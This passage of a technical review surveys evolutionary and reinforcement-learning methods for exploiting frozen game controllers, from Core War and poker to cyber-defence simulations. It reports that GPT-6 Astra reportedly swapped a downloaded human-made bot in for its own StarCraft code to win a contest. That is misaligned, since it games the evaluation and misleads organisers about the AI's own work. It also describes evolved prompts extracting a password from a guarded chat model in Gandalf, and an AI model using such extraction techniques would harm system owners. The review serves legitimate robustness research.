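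A genome can also hold the weights of a formula that scores possible moves. Hingston, Preuss and Spierling (2010), in *RedTNet*, used this encoding in a strategy game played on a network of connected locations. The red side wins by holding every location in a critical set at the same time, and the blue side wins if it prevents this until time runs out. Each round, a player generates random sets of troop movements, rates them all and makes the best one. The simplest formula is

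rating = w₁ × average distance to the nearest critical location + w₂ × shortest such distance

and evolution adjusts w₁ and w₂. A longer version adds two weights for each location, one for holding it and one for the opponent holding it, so the evolved numbers show directly which places the attacker values.

The players in *RedTNet* were scoring rules of this kind, not neural networks. Hingston and colleagues trace the idea of evolving an attacker against a fixed defence to earlier work by Upton and colleagues, who tuned a red team's parameters to defeat a set of security procedures. Hingston and colleagues also suggest that game designers could judge a built-in opponent by how hard it is to beat by search.

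### Grammars, behaviour trees and programs

A grammar is a set of templates for writing valid rules. One template might be "if condition, then action", and others list the available conditions and actions. In grammatical evolution, the genome is a list of integers, each used to make the next choice the templates leave open. The usual method divides the integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one.

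*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a grammar for attackers in a simulated computer network. A condition compares one of five observed quantities with 0, 1 or 2, using one of three comparison signs, and the attacker has ten actions. If, for example, the next four integers are 13, 6, 4 and 25, dividing 13 by 5 leaves remainder 3, which selects option 3, counting from zero: the number of servers discovered. The 6 selects "greater than", the 4 selects the constant 1, and the 25 selects the action that degrades services. The finished rule is "if you have discovered more than one server, degrade services".

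Changing the 13 to 14 is a small and sensible mutation that replaces the number of servers with the level of access the attacker has gained. But other integers decide whether the program contains one rule or several. Changing one of those can shift every later integer to a different choice, which may rewrite most of the program. Crossover causes the same problem. The evolved rules are easy to read if there are few of them.

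A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy. For most purposes it needs only two kinds of branching point. A sequence runs its branches in order until one fails, and a selector tries its branches in order until one succeeds. The runner's rule is a selector whose first branch is a sequence that checks for the left edge and then steps right, and whose second branch steps left. Mutation replaces a node or a branch, and crossover exchanges whole branches between two trees, so a useful manoeuvre can move intact from one attacker to another. GAME, an algorithm that evolves opposing teams, uses this encoding. A person can follow a small tree like a flowchart, though evolved trees often collect branches that never run.

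Program code is the most expressive of these encodings, because a program can remember earlier moves, fit a model to the target's behaviour or simulate several turns ahead. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes genetic programming as a search over executable structures of varying length, with operators that change a structure's size and shape but keep its syntax correct. Even with correct syntax, most random edits to a working program make it useless. Evolving code therefore requires either a restricted language or a better source of edits than chance.

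### Comparing tables with grammars

Hemberg and colleagues used a network game that extends CAGE Challenge 4, a public contest for automated cyber defence. A red team of up to six agents tries to disrupt a blue team's mission, while five blue agents monitor machines, set decoys, restore systems and block traffic. Simulated staff work on the same machines. Blue loses points, and red gains them, whenever a staff member cannot complete a task, even if a blue action caused the failure. Red can therefore gain points by provoking blue into defensive actions that disrupt the staff's work.

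The first encoding was a table of 180 numbers that set Red's action probabilities. Red's states describe how far it has got into a machine, from knowing that the machine exists to having full control of it. Two algorithms tuned the table. A genetic algorithm restricted each value to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 before rescaling, so values of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 became probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. An evolution strategy, which adds small random amounts to the numbers, used continuous values. The second encoding was the grammar, whose genomes had 1,000 integers.

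Each population had ten candidates and ran for at least 20 generations, with six trials per set-up. In one-sided runs, the opponent was a fixed finite-state machine (a hand-written table of states and actions), not a neural network. In two-sided runs, red and blue evolved together, and every red candidate played every blue one, for 100 pairings per generation.

Evolving blue revealed little about the encodings, because the random first population always contained a controller with the perfect score of 0. The fixed red opponent was evidently easy to stop. Evolving red was harder, and the scores kept improving during the runs. The grammar reached scores about ten times as high as the tables did, and tables with restricted values did better than tables with continuous ones. Letting the grammar use more observed quantities improved both the best and the average attacker, even though it enlarged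 the search space.

When both sides evolved, neither matched the peak scores of the one-sided runs, and both sides' scores fluctuated. The lower scores don't show that the coevolved attackers were weaker, because their defenders were adapting to them, while the one-sided attackers faced an opponent that never changed. Testing both kinds of attacker against the same unfamiliar defenders would have settled which was stronger, but Hemberg and colleagues did not do this and list it as a limitation. They also scored each match on only two simulations, so luck probably inflated some of the best scores. The useful result for attacking a frozen controller is that the grammar did much better than the tables when red evolved against a fixed opponent.

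### Using a language model to write the mutations

In the same study, Hemberg and colleagues tried a different mutation operator for the grammar. They asked a language model to alter the finished code instead of changing integers. With a bare request, the model called functions that did not exist. Adding the grammar to the request fixed the syntax, but the model then made only trivial changes. Asking it to expand the code produced new conditions that made little sense in the game. The edits became sensible only after the researchers told the model to consider itself a cyber security expert.

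About 92% of GPT-3.5's edits were valid, as were 99% of a much smaller sample from Phi-4, which ran more slowly on the researchers' own hardware. But red attackers evolved with the language model scored lower than those evolved with ordinary mutation. The grammar already ruled out most broken programs, so the model's knowledge of code added less than it would in an unrestricted language. Both models were also old or small by 2025 standards.

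### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, where random edits usually fail. In this 1984 programming game, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and take turns executing. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own code. A process that reaches a DAT instruction dies, so one common strategy, bombing, is to scatter DATs through the memory. Other warriors copy themselves widely or scan for enemies before attacking. Earlier researchers evolved warriors by genetic programming, but mostly succeeded only with much smaller memories.

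The algorithm, also called Digital Red Queen, works in rounds. It starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it, then a third to do well in a battle that includes the first two, and so on. It never changes the earlier warriors. In the full version, each new warrior faces up to ten of them.

A battle with N warriors distributes N points evenly over its timesteps, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points equally. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, they split the first half's single point and the survivor takes the second half's point, so the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. A warrior gains by staying alive, and gains more if it kills the others early. Each score is an average over 20 battles with random starting positions, so a warrior can't hard-code its opponent's location.

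Each round uses MAP-Elites to search for warriors, with a grid that sorts them by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual for the game's language and one stored warrior, with instructions to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. The prompt includes no battle results, which affect the search only by determining whether the altered program is kept. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

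### Specialists against generalists

The first experiment stopped after one round. It evolved a separate attacker against each of 294 human-written warriors, which is the same task as attacking a frozen controller. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. When the model wrote eight warriors, 22.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one of them. The evolved warriors together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%. Those totals count a win or tie by any evolved warrior, even if it was evolved against a different opponent.

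However, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average. Most evolved to defeat one opponent and few others, which may be acceptable when the aim is to find a flaw in a particular controller.

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human warriors and ran each for 20 rounds, collecting 1,920 archives. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors. The average share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, even in a version where each new warrior faced only the previous champion. One of the better warriors beat 80.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 84.5%, although the search had not trained it on that collection.

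When strategies had only the previous champion to beat, the champions often formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. Evolving strategies against up to ten past champions also cut the number of these cycles by 77%.

### Convergence in behaviour but not in code

The champions of different runs also became more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its score against each human warrior, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. Within each run, the champions' scores also changed more slowly over time. This slowing was partly a result of the method, because one new opponent makes less difference to a large group than to a small one. The convergence between runs is harder to explain, because the runs began with different warriors and did not interact.

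The effect was weak and appeared only in the combined statistics of many runs. The fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Because two warriors with the same list of scores may still win in different ways, the measure shows convergence in results more than in tactics.

The code did not converge. A separate language model converted each program's text into a list of numbers, and the variation in these numbers stayed roughly constant. Ten attacks with different code may therefore have much the same effect, so researchers need to watch how the attacks play to count distinct weaknesses.

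In the archive, warriors that started many processes did best, probably because an opponent has to kill every process to win. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread across more of the memory did better. These patterns come from averaging scores earned against different opponents, so they are only a rough guide.

Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments the language model wrote in the code may be false. A comment describing a trap is a guess about what the instructions do, and running the program without those instructions would test it. Some warriors also exploited oddities of the simulator, such as arithmetic that produced extremely large numbers, until the researchers modified the simulator. All the opponents in these experiments were programs, so the results show that this kind of search finds specialised attacks, but they do not show that it finds the flaws of a trained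 network.

### Foundation-model self-play

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, evolved Python programs for both players in a chase game called Car Tag. A fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn at will on an unlimited plane. Each player chooses a direction at every step, and the pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. The evader scores the fraction of those steps it survives and the pursuer scores the rest, so a catch at step 400 gives the evader 0.4 and the pursuer 0.6. Each pairing played 100 games from random starting positions.

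GPT-4o wrote the players. Before a new program could compete, it had to pass tests showing that it ran quickly and did not crash, and the model revised it until it did. The search continued until each side had 250 programs, in four versions:

- The basic version kept one pursuer and one evader, showed the model both programs and their score, and asked for an improvement.
- Novelty search asked for programs unlike those already stored and kept the new ones regardless of how well they played.
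- The quality-diversity version also asked for something new, but when a program resembled a stored one, the two competed and the better one stayed.
- An open-loop baseline asked the model for new programs without showing it any scores.

The quality-diversity version works like MAP-Elites without a grid. It finds a new program's nearest neighbours from a numerical representation of its text, then uses the language model to judge whether the program is truly different. The designer does not have to guess which features will matter, but the method sorts attackers by their code, and the Core War results show that code can vary a great deal while behaviour stays similar.

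The searches produced a wide range of players. Some predicted the opponent's path with statistical filters, and some evaders steered around imaginary obstacles. The best pursuers planned ahead with tree search or a small genetic algorithm, while the best evaders followed simple rules such as turning away from the pursuer's predicted position. Dharna and colleagues entered the champions in a tournament with several human-designed players. The quality-diversity champions matched or beat two of the human-designed pursuers and matched a human-designed evader that turns at right angles. The differences between versions were not statistically significant.

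It is hard to say how much the search contributed, because the open-loop baseline's best pursuer also beat the two human-written ones, even though GPT-4o received no scores. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good pursuit methods from textbooks and public code. The baseline's evaders were weaker, so feedback may have mattered more there. As in Core War, both sides of Car Tag were programs, not neural networks.

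In their second game, Gandalf, the defender was a neural network, though it was a chat model and not a trained game player. Attack programs tried to extract a password from GPT-4o mini, which had seven levels of protection. The open-loop baseline won a median of only 15% of its games at levels three and four and none at levels five and six. The quality-diversity search won 70% at levels three and four, 100% at level five and 90% at level six. Search clearly helped where the model could not already produce the answer. Nothing beat level seven, which combined filters on the incoming request with filters on the reply. The reply filters caught attacks that disguised the request, and the request filters caught attacks that disguised the reply, because these had to ask for the disguise too openly.

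### Checking where a strategy came from

A language model with internet access can also copy a winning strategy. StarSkirmish is a contest in which language models write programs to play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. According to Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, each model has an hour to write a bot in C++, and all the bots play the Protoss faction on one of three maps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one of the two leading entrants.

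On 2 October 2026, after losing repeatedly to human-written bots, GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and ran it in place of its own code. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) gives the same account. The contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, restored the earlier code and let the model continue. According to Kotzer, McPheeters reported a few hours later that the model could now beat top-tier bots.

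The contest did not use evolutionary search, but the same thing could happen in an evolutionary search. A fitness function that counts only wins gives a copied bot full credit, and the bot's descendants would then fill the population. The researcher would be measuring how a well-known human-written program fares against the target, while believing that the search had discovered a new attack. Cutting off network access during the search prevents direct copying. Saving every candidate with its parent also helps, because the researcher can then trace a sudden jump in strength to a specific edit.

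Comparing the winner with published programs would reveal a direct copy, but not a strategy that the model had rebuilt from its training data. The open-loop baseline of Dharna and colleagues is a better test for that. If the model can write an equally good attacker without seeing any results, the attack did not come from the search, though the weakness in the target is still real.

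## Evolving neural-network attackers, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

A neural-network attacker can respond to positions it has never encountered, and its designer does not have to guess which conditions will matter, but its strategy is hard to interpret. The designer still chooses the network's inputs and outputs, and usually its layers, while evolution finds the weights.

### Mutating the weights of a fixed network

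A genome that lists every weight is long even for a small network. In Legends of Code and Magic, which has 244 inputs and 145 actions, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units has 25,105 weights, including biases.

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, describe a genetic algorithm for such lists without crossover. It keeps an archive of N networks. In each generation it copies randomly chosen parents from the archive and adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every weight of every copy. It then scores the copies, pools them with the archive and keeps the best N.

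The right σ depends on the size of the network. If a network has d weights, a mutation moves them a distance of about σ√d. With σ = 0.01, that distance is 1.6 for the card-game network and 22 for a network with five million weights. A σ that modestly changes a small network can therefore wreck a large one.

Crossover is awkward for networks because different genomes can encode the same network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, rearranges the genome but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose one parent stores three useful units in the order A, B, C and the other stores them as C, B, A. A child that takes its first two units from the first parent and its third from the second gets A, B, A and has lost C.

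### NEAT: growing the network as well

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, avoids this problem by recording where each connection came from. It evolves the network's structure as well as its weights. Every network starts with only inputs and outputs. A mutation can change weights, connect two unconnected units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, NEAT disables the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the new unit has weight 1 and the connection out of it has the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

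Each new connection permanently gets the next number from a counter shared by the whole population. Suppose one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a fitter parent has 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. NEAT matches the connections both parents have (1, 2 and 5) and takes each weight from either parent at random. It takes the other connections only from the fitter parent, so the child has connections 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

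A new structure usually plays worse than the established ones until mutation has tuned its weights. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, measuring similarity by their numbered connections and differences in weights, and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. Suppose ten similar networks each win 50% of their games and a newcomer with a different structure wins 30%. If reproduction depended on win rate alone, the newcomer would get about 6% of the offspring. Dividing by species size gives the ten networks a combined fitness of 0.5 and leaves the newcomer with 0.3, so the newcomer's species gets 37.5% of the offspring.

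### Evolution strategies: estimating a direction

An evolution strategy keeps one network instead of a population. Let θ be its list of weights. In each generation, the algorithm creates P variations, θ + σε₁ to θ + σε_P, where each ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It plays games with each variation to get the scores F₁ to F_P, and then updates the network:

new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Pε_P) / (Pσ)

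where α sets the size of the step. Variations that scored well pull θ towards them more strongly than those that scored badly. The sum divided by Pσ estimates the gradient of the average score of randomly varied copies of θ, although no one has differentiated the game or the network.

Take a network with two weights, σ = 0.1 and four variations in opposite pairs:

| ε | Win rate |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 60% |
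| (−1, −0.5) | 40% |
| (0.5, −1) | 55% |
| (−0.5, 1) | 45% |

The weighted sum is 0.2 × (1, 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.5, −1) = (0.25, 0). Dividing by Pσ = 0.4 gives (0.625, 0), so with α = 0.1 the first weight rises by 0.0625. The second weight does not change because the two pairs' contributions to it, 0.1 and −0.1, cancel. If all four variations had the same win rate, the sum would be zero and neither weight would change.

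The update improves the average score of varied copies, so it favours networks that still play well when all their weights shift slightly. This helps if the scores are noisy, but it may make the search miss an exploit that only a precisely tuned network can carry out.

### Network size, memory and game length

NEAT suits small attackers, especially when the designer does not know what structure the task needs. It adds units and connections a few at a time, so it would take very long to build a network that takes a screen image as input. The other two methods can handle much larger networks. In 2026, Nisioti and colleagues used both to train networks of more than a million weights on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles played from pixels. Both methods learned the puzzles better than reinforcement learning did with the same budget.

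An attacker needs memory if the game hides information or if the attacker has to work out the target's habits during play. Reinforcement learning usually trains a network with memory by tracing errors back through its earlier steps. Evolution only has to run the network forwards, so memory adds weights to the genome but does not change the procedure. NEAT can also evolve memory by adding connections that loop back.

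All three methods need only one score per game, so they do not have to work out which of 500 moves led to the result. But a long game takes more computation and still yields only one score, whereas reinforcement learning can learn from rewards during the game if the game provides them. Evolution is therefore most attractive when only the final result counts and games take little computation to play.

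### ASHE, a series of evolved poker players

*Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, 2018) presents the fullest example of networks evolved to exploit opponents, a series of poker-playing networks called ASHE. They play heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player game in which a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. ASHE's weights stay fixed during a match, but its memory lets it adjust to whoever it is playing instead of specialising in one fixed opponent.

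ASHE 1.0 has two modules built from long short-term memory (LSTM) blocks, which can hold information over many steps. One follows the current hand and resets when the hand ends. The other resets only when the opponent changes, so it can collect information about how that opponent plays. Both receive the betting round, the strength of ASHE's cards, the chips each side has committed and the amount needed to call relative to the pot. Another network turns the modules' outputs into a number between −1 and 1 that sets how aggressively to play, and hand-written rules convert the number into a fold, a call or a raise.

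Li evolved all the weights against four rule-based programs, each with an obvious fault. Scared Limper folds to almost any raise, Calling Machine never folds, Hothead Maniac bluffs constantly, and Candid Statistician always bets according to the strength of its cards. Beating them requires different and sometimes opposite strategies.

The amounts to be won also differ greatly, so total winnings would have made a poor fitness function. Suppose the best results in the population are 40, 36, 10 and 1 big blinds per hand. A specialist that matches the two largest and wins nothing else totals 76, while an all-rounder that earns 80% of the best result against everyone totals only 69.6. Li therefore divided each result by the best in the population before averaging:

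fitness = average over opponents of (own winnings / best winnings by any candidate)

This gives the specialist 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.8.

Each of the 50 candidates played 1,000 hands against each opponent, with 500 deals played once from each seat. A run of 250 generations took 50 million hands. To limit the effect of luck, Li split the surviving top 30% into two tiers. Those that scored above the survivors' average could reproduce and were not mutated. The rest stayed in the population and mutated but could not reproduce, so a good network was not immediately lost after a run of bad cards.

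The champions of 21 runs won far more from the four programs than Slumbot did. Slumbot is a top-ranking program that plays a precomputed approximation of an equilibrium. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand, with ASHE 2.3, the final version, for comparison:

| Opponent | ASHE 1.0 | ASHE 2.3 | Slumbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Limper | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Calling Machine | 40.4 | 48.8 | 2.8 |
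| Hothead Maniac | 36.2 | 46.0 | 5.0 |
| Candid Statistician | 9.8 | 14.3 | 4.5 |

The best champion changed its play to suit each opponent. It folded on 24.9% of its chances to do so against Candid Statistician, whose raises meant strong cards, but on only 4.9% against Hothead Maniac. It raised 99.4% of the time against Scared Limper before the first shared cards appeared.

### ASHE against Slumbot

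In direct play, the ASHE 1.0 champions lost 0.43 big blinds per hand to the 2016 version of Slumbot. They tended to raise heavily with strong cards, and Slumbot folded. Li then restricted the raises to five sizes, so that each size covered a wider range of hands, and the loss fell to 0.12.

ASHE 2.0 replaced the aggression number with two evolved estimates, the probability that the opponent will fold to a bet and the probability that ASHE has the better hand. Part of the input comes from a non-evolved table of statistics on the opponent's past actions. ASHE then calculates the expected result of each action, assuming that an opponent who does not fold will call and that no one bets again.

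Suppose each player has put in 10 chips, and ASHE has a 30% chance of holding the better hand. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 chips. If ASHE bets 20 and the opponent folds half the time, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 30) = −1. Bluffing is therefore better than checking, as long as the estimate of how often the opponent folds is right.

Later versions improved against the stronger 2017 Slumbot:

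| Version | Main change | Generations | Result against Slumbot 2017 (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | | 250 | −0.269 ± 0.080 |
| 2.0 | estimates and opponent statistics | 500 | 0.005 ± 0.061 |
| 2.1 | default statistics, and statistics by type of shared cards | 500 | 0.069 ± 0.050 |
| 2.2 | looking ahead to later bets | 750 | 0.128 ± 0.067 |
| 2.3 | estimating the opponent's range of hands | 1,200 | 0.141 |

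Slumbot's strategy is fixed and each side played both seats, so a positive result for ASHE is a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability. For ASHE 2.2, the bottom of the error range is about 0.06 big blinds per hand. Li found in the game records that Slumbot bluffed too often when it was one card short of a flush, and that ASHE 2.2 learned to call and then bluff back on the next round if the flush did not arrive.

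It is hard to say how much of this progress came from evolution, because Li redesigned the player by hand between versions, ran longer searches and added four less exploitable training opponents. The choice of opponents clearly mattered. In version 2.0, a player trained only against overly aggressive and overly timid styles did badly against Calling Machine and Candid Statistician. The best results came from training first against very weak programs and then against better ones.

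All the training opponents were rule-based, and Slumbot is not a neural network either. The only neural opponents were other versions of ASHE, in a final tournament. ASHE 2.3 beat version 1.0 by 1.09 big blinds per hand and version 2.0 by 0.13, and tied with version 2.2. ASHE shows that evolution can train a network with memory to exploit opponents, including a strong one it never met in training. But because no version's fitness depended on beating a network, it is only indirect evidence about attacks on neural controllers.

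### The 2021 hybrid with reinforcement learning

Fifty million hands is a lot for one training run, so *Efficient Opponent Exploitation in No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker* (2021) tried to reduce the number by combining evolution with DQN, a reinforcement-learning method. The method keeps eight evolving networks and four copies of a DQN learner, all with the same structure. The DQN learner trains on a store of experience that includes the evolving networks' games. After each generation, copies of the learner replace the weakest evolving networks. Copies that play well survive and reproduce, and selection removes the rest.

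The opponents were a player that acts at random and four rule-based programs, none of which used neural networks. Against the random player, DQN learned quickly but levelled off at about 8.5 big blinds per hand. Evolution needed many more games but reached a higher win rate, matching an estimate of the maximum possible. The hybrid learned faster than evolution and finished above DQN.

Evolution made no progress against the rule-based programs over tens of thousands of games until the network had an LSTM layer. With that layer and a limit of 40,000 training games, the hybrid did best against all four programs. DQN converged on weaker strategies, and evolution alone reached the limit too early. The hybrid generally did better within the limit when it inserted more DQN copies, even though selection discarded most of them.

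The limit put pure evolution at a severe disadvantage. Each fitness score took 2,000 games, so evolution had at most 20 generations, and fewer than three if the limit covered the games of all eight networks together. The hidden layers in the original design also contain more than five million weights, a very large number for a population of eight to search. The result shows that the hybrid is better when games are scarce, but not that it would still be better after the millions of hands Li used.

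### Connect 4 and two attacker-defender games

Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, gave each method the same training time instead of the same number of games. Both sides were neural networks that trained together. The reinforcement-learning method was A2C (advantage actor-critic), in which one network chooses actions and another predicts the result. There were three evolution strategies, all simpler than the one above or different in how they use the scores:

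- (1+1)-ES tries one variation at a time and switches to it if it scores better.
- Fitness-based ES also tries one variation, but moves only part of the way towards it.
- The cross-entropy method tries several and moves to a weighted average of the best.

For tree search, they used AlphaZero and a variant that uses the cross-entropy method instead of gradients to fit the network to the search results.

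After an hour of training on Connect 4, (1+1)-ES produced the best player when players could not search during the game, followed by the cross-entropy method. When every player could search, the two AlphaZero versions were best. Search during play mattered more than the training method, since players that searched won over 90% of their games against players that didn't.

The second game, SNAPT, simulates an attack on a network of three computers. The attacker tries to compromise machines while the defender secures them or looks for intrusions. Without search during play, the gradient-free AlphaZero attacker averaged 68 wins per 100 games and the A2C attacker averaged 62.5. The AlphaZero attacker won every game against three of the neural defenders. Its evolutionary step rewarded networks for matching the results of a tree search, not for beating a defender, so this was not an evolved attack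 in the usual sense.

CyberBattleSim, the third game, is a larger simulation with six machines and 1,542 possible attacker actions. Here Shashkov and colleagues also tried alternating one step of A2C with one step of an evolution strategy. After 24 hours of training, every attacker played every defender. The table gives the attacker's average reward, so a good attacker has a high number and a good defender a low one:

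| Training method | As attacker | As defender |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 349 | 296 |
| A2C alternating with fitness-based ES | 345 | 189 |
| A2C alternating with cross-entropy | 340 | 233 |
| Fitness-based ES | 323 | 205 |
| Cross-entropy | 293 | 216 |
| (1+1)-ES | 98 | 300 |
| Untrained | 38 | 279 |

Alternating A2C with fitness-based ES gave the best defender and an attacker about as good as the best. A2C alone trained a strong attacker but a defender worse than one acting at random. (1+1)-ES, the best method in Connect 4, failed to train either a good attacker or a good defender. Shashkov and colleagues blame its aggressive updates, since it replaces the whole network after a single better score.

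They trained only one network per method, so a second run could change the order, and the small gaps between the top three attackers mean little. But the reversal for (1+1)-ES is large enough to show that a method's success in one game does not reliably predict its success in another. The alternating method's result agrees with the poker hybrid's, although the two studies combined different algorithms in different ways.

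### Tasks that come in stages or change

An attacker often has to learn in stages, for example by beating weak versions of a target before facing the full one. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) tested staged learning without opponents. In one task, a network had to tell whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd or even. It started with two inputs and gained another each time it succeeded, up to six. NEAT and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which weights should change together, completed every stage. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each update, got no further than the first stage.

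PPO solved the six-input problem perfectly when it trained on that problem from the start, while NEAT did slightly worse without the stages. PPO could therefore learn the final task directly but not in stages. In a maze with seven markers to pass in order, NEAT reached five on average with a simple robot, while PPO reached one. When a four-legged robot replaced the simple one, NEAT also stopped at the first marker, so it lost its advantage once the body was harder to control.

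The 2026 comparison by Nisioti and colleagues covers tasks that change without warning, roughly what an attacker faces when its target is retrained. It gave the same computing budget to a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy, PPO and several PPO variants designed for changing tasks. The genetic algorithm learned the new tasks best in 10 of 18 settings. The evolution strategy best balanced learning new tasks with remembering old ones in eight settings, and no reinforcement-learning method clearly led on that measure in any. On a simulated running robot, however, the reinforcement-learning methods scored higher even when the task never changed.

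Some of the changes reversed the effect of the controls. In two of those settings, the evolution strategy learned only one arrangement of the controls, because after the switch all its variations scored almost the same and it had no direction to improve in. The genetic algorithm had a more spread-out population and learned both arrangements. Rewarding unusual behaviour also helped in a hard exploration task, where the best network found the solution again after 57% of changes, compared with 11% for the plain genetic algorithm.

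The study may understate how well the genetic algorithm can find attacks. The study scored each population by averaging the weights of all its networks into one network, which can play worse than the population's best member. A researcher looking for an exploit would keep the best member instead.

### Choosing between evolution and reinforcement learning

Evolution usually needs more games than reinforcement learning, but it is easy to spread over many machines. In Li's first experiment, each generation consisted of 200 separate matches, which could all run at once. Suppose a target makes three decisions per hand and spends 10 milliseconds on each. Fifty million hands then take 17 days on one machine and about four hours on 100. If the target searches for one second before each decision, the same run takes nearly five years on one machine and 17 days on 100.

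Reinforcement learning can also play games in parallel, but its machines have to send back either records of the moves or gradients as large as the network. In an evolution strategy, machines that share their random seeds can reconstruct each other's variations, so they only need to exchange scores. Freezing the target also reduces the number of games. When attackers and defenders train together and every candidate plays every opponent, 50 candidates per side require 2,500 pairings per generation, while 50 attackers against one frozen target require 50.

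Sparse rewards favour evolution over reinforcement learning only when some candidates do better than others, because evolution can then rank them by a single result at the end of a long game. If every candidate loses, evolution stalls, just as reinforcement learning did against the later AlphaZero checkpoints in chess.

Neither evolution nor reinforcement learning consistently achieves better final results. Evolution overtook DQN against the random poker player, while gradient methods did better on the running robot and trained the best attacker in CyberBattleSim. None of these studies froze a trained network and gave both methods the same number of games to beat it. The best-known attacks on strong neural players, in simulated humanoid contests and in Go, used reinforcement learning.

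When the target is slow, the poker hybrid has a practical advantage over running evolution and reinforcement learning separately. The games used to score evolved candidates also train the reinforcement learner, which gets that experience without any extra moves from the target.

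## Evolving starting positions in which the controller fails

A researcher can also leave the opponent unchanged and evolve the position from which the target starts. The genome describes this starting position, for example where the players stand, which pieces are on the board or how fast a car is moving. The simulator sets up the position, the target plays from it, and the fitness function measures how badly the target does.

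Evolving starting positions is often easier than evolving an attacker, because no candidate has to be good at the game. The games can also be short, since they can start shortly before the controller fails. The search is less likely to stall at the start, because even a strong controller usually handles some positions worse than others.

The result is weaker, though, because a failure shows only that the target makes a mistake in a given position. It does not show that an opponent could force the game into that position, or even that the position could arise in normal play. Losing from a position is also not always a mistake, because some positions are lost for any player, so the search needs a standard of comparison.

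### Regret

Regret, the gap between the best possible result and the target's own, provides this standard. Let θ be a starting position, and let V(A, B) be the average result for A when A plays B from that position. Then

regret(θ) = V(best player, target) − V(target, target)

The opponent is the target in both terms, and only the player facing it changes. From an evenly balanced position, the target's average result against itself is 0, so its regret equals its exploitability. From a lopsided position, the second term accounts for the advantage. If any player facing the target would lose from the position, both terms are equally low and the regret is 0.

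The best possible player of a complex game is unknown, so a weaker reference player takes its place. The measured value is then only a lower bound, as it is with an evolved attacker.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used regret as the fitness function for an evolutionary search called MADRID. Their target was TiZero, a neural network that plays 11-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, largely by self-play, and was the strongest program for that version of the game. A result counts as 1 if the player on the near side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens. A single comparison can turn out in several ways:

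| Reference against TiZero | TiZero against itself | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| scores (1) | scores (1) | 0 |
| scores (1) | no goal (0) | 1 |
| no goal (0) | concedes (−1) | 1 |
| scores (1) | concedes (−1) | 2 |

In the last row, the reference scores from a position where TiZero concedes a goal when playing the same side against the same opponent. The regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest possible value.

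A high regret can reflect two faults. TiZero may play the near side worse than the reference, for example by wasting a chance the reference takes. Or it may defend badly on the far side against a style of play it never meets when it plays itself. The second fault is closer to what an evolved attacker would exploit.

### How MADRID searched the football field

Each genome, which Samvelyan and colleagues call a level, lists the x and y coordinates of 20 players and the ball, 42 numbers in all. The game's own software controls the two goalkeepers, who always start near their goals. Mutation adds a random amount to the coordinates, typically about 0.1 in an area 1.8 units long and 0.8 wide.

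The search used a version of MAP-Elites with ideas from CMA-ES for choosing better mutations. The archive divides the field into 160 cells by ball position and pairs each cell with each of 51 reference players, giving 8,160 places. Each place holds the level with the highest regret found for that pair. The reference players were 48 checkpoints saved during TiZero's training and the game's easy, medium and hard built-in bots.

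Samvelyan and colleagues evaluated each level by simulating play for up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stopping if either side scored. Because the game has random elements, they averaged the regret over four repeats. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

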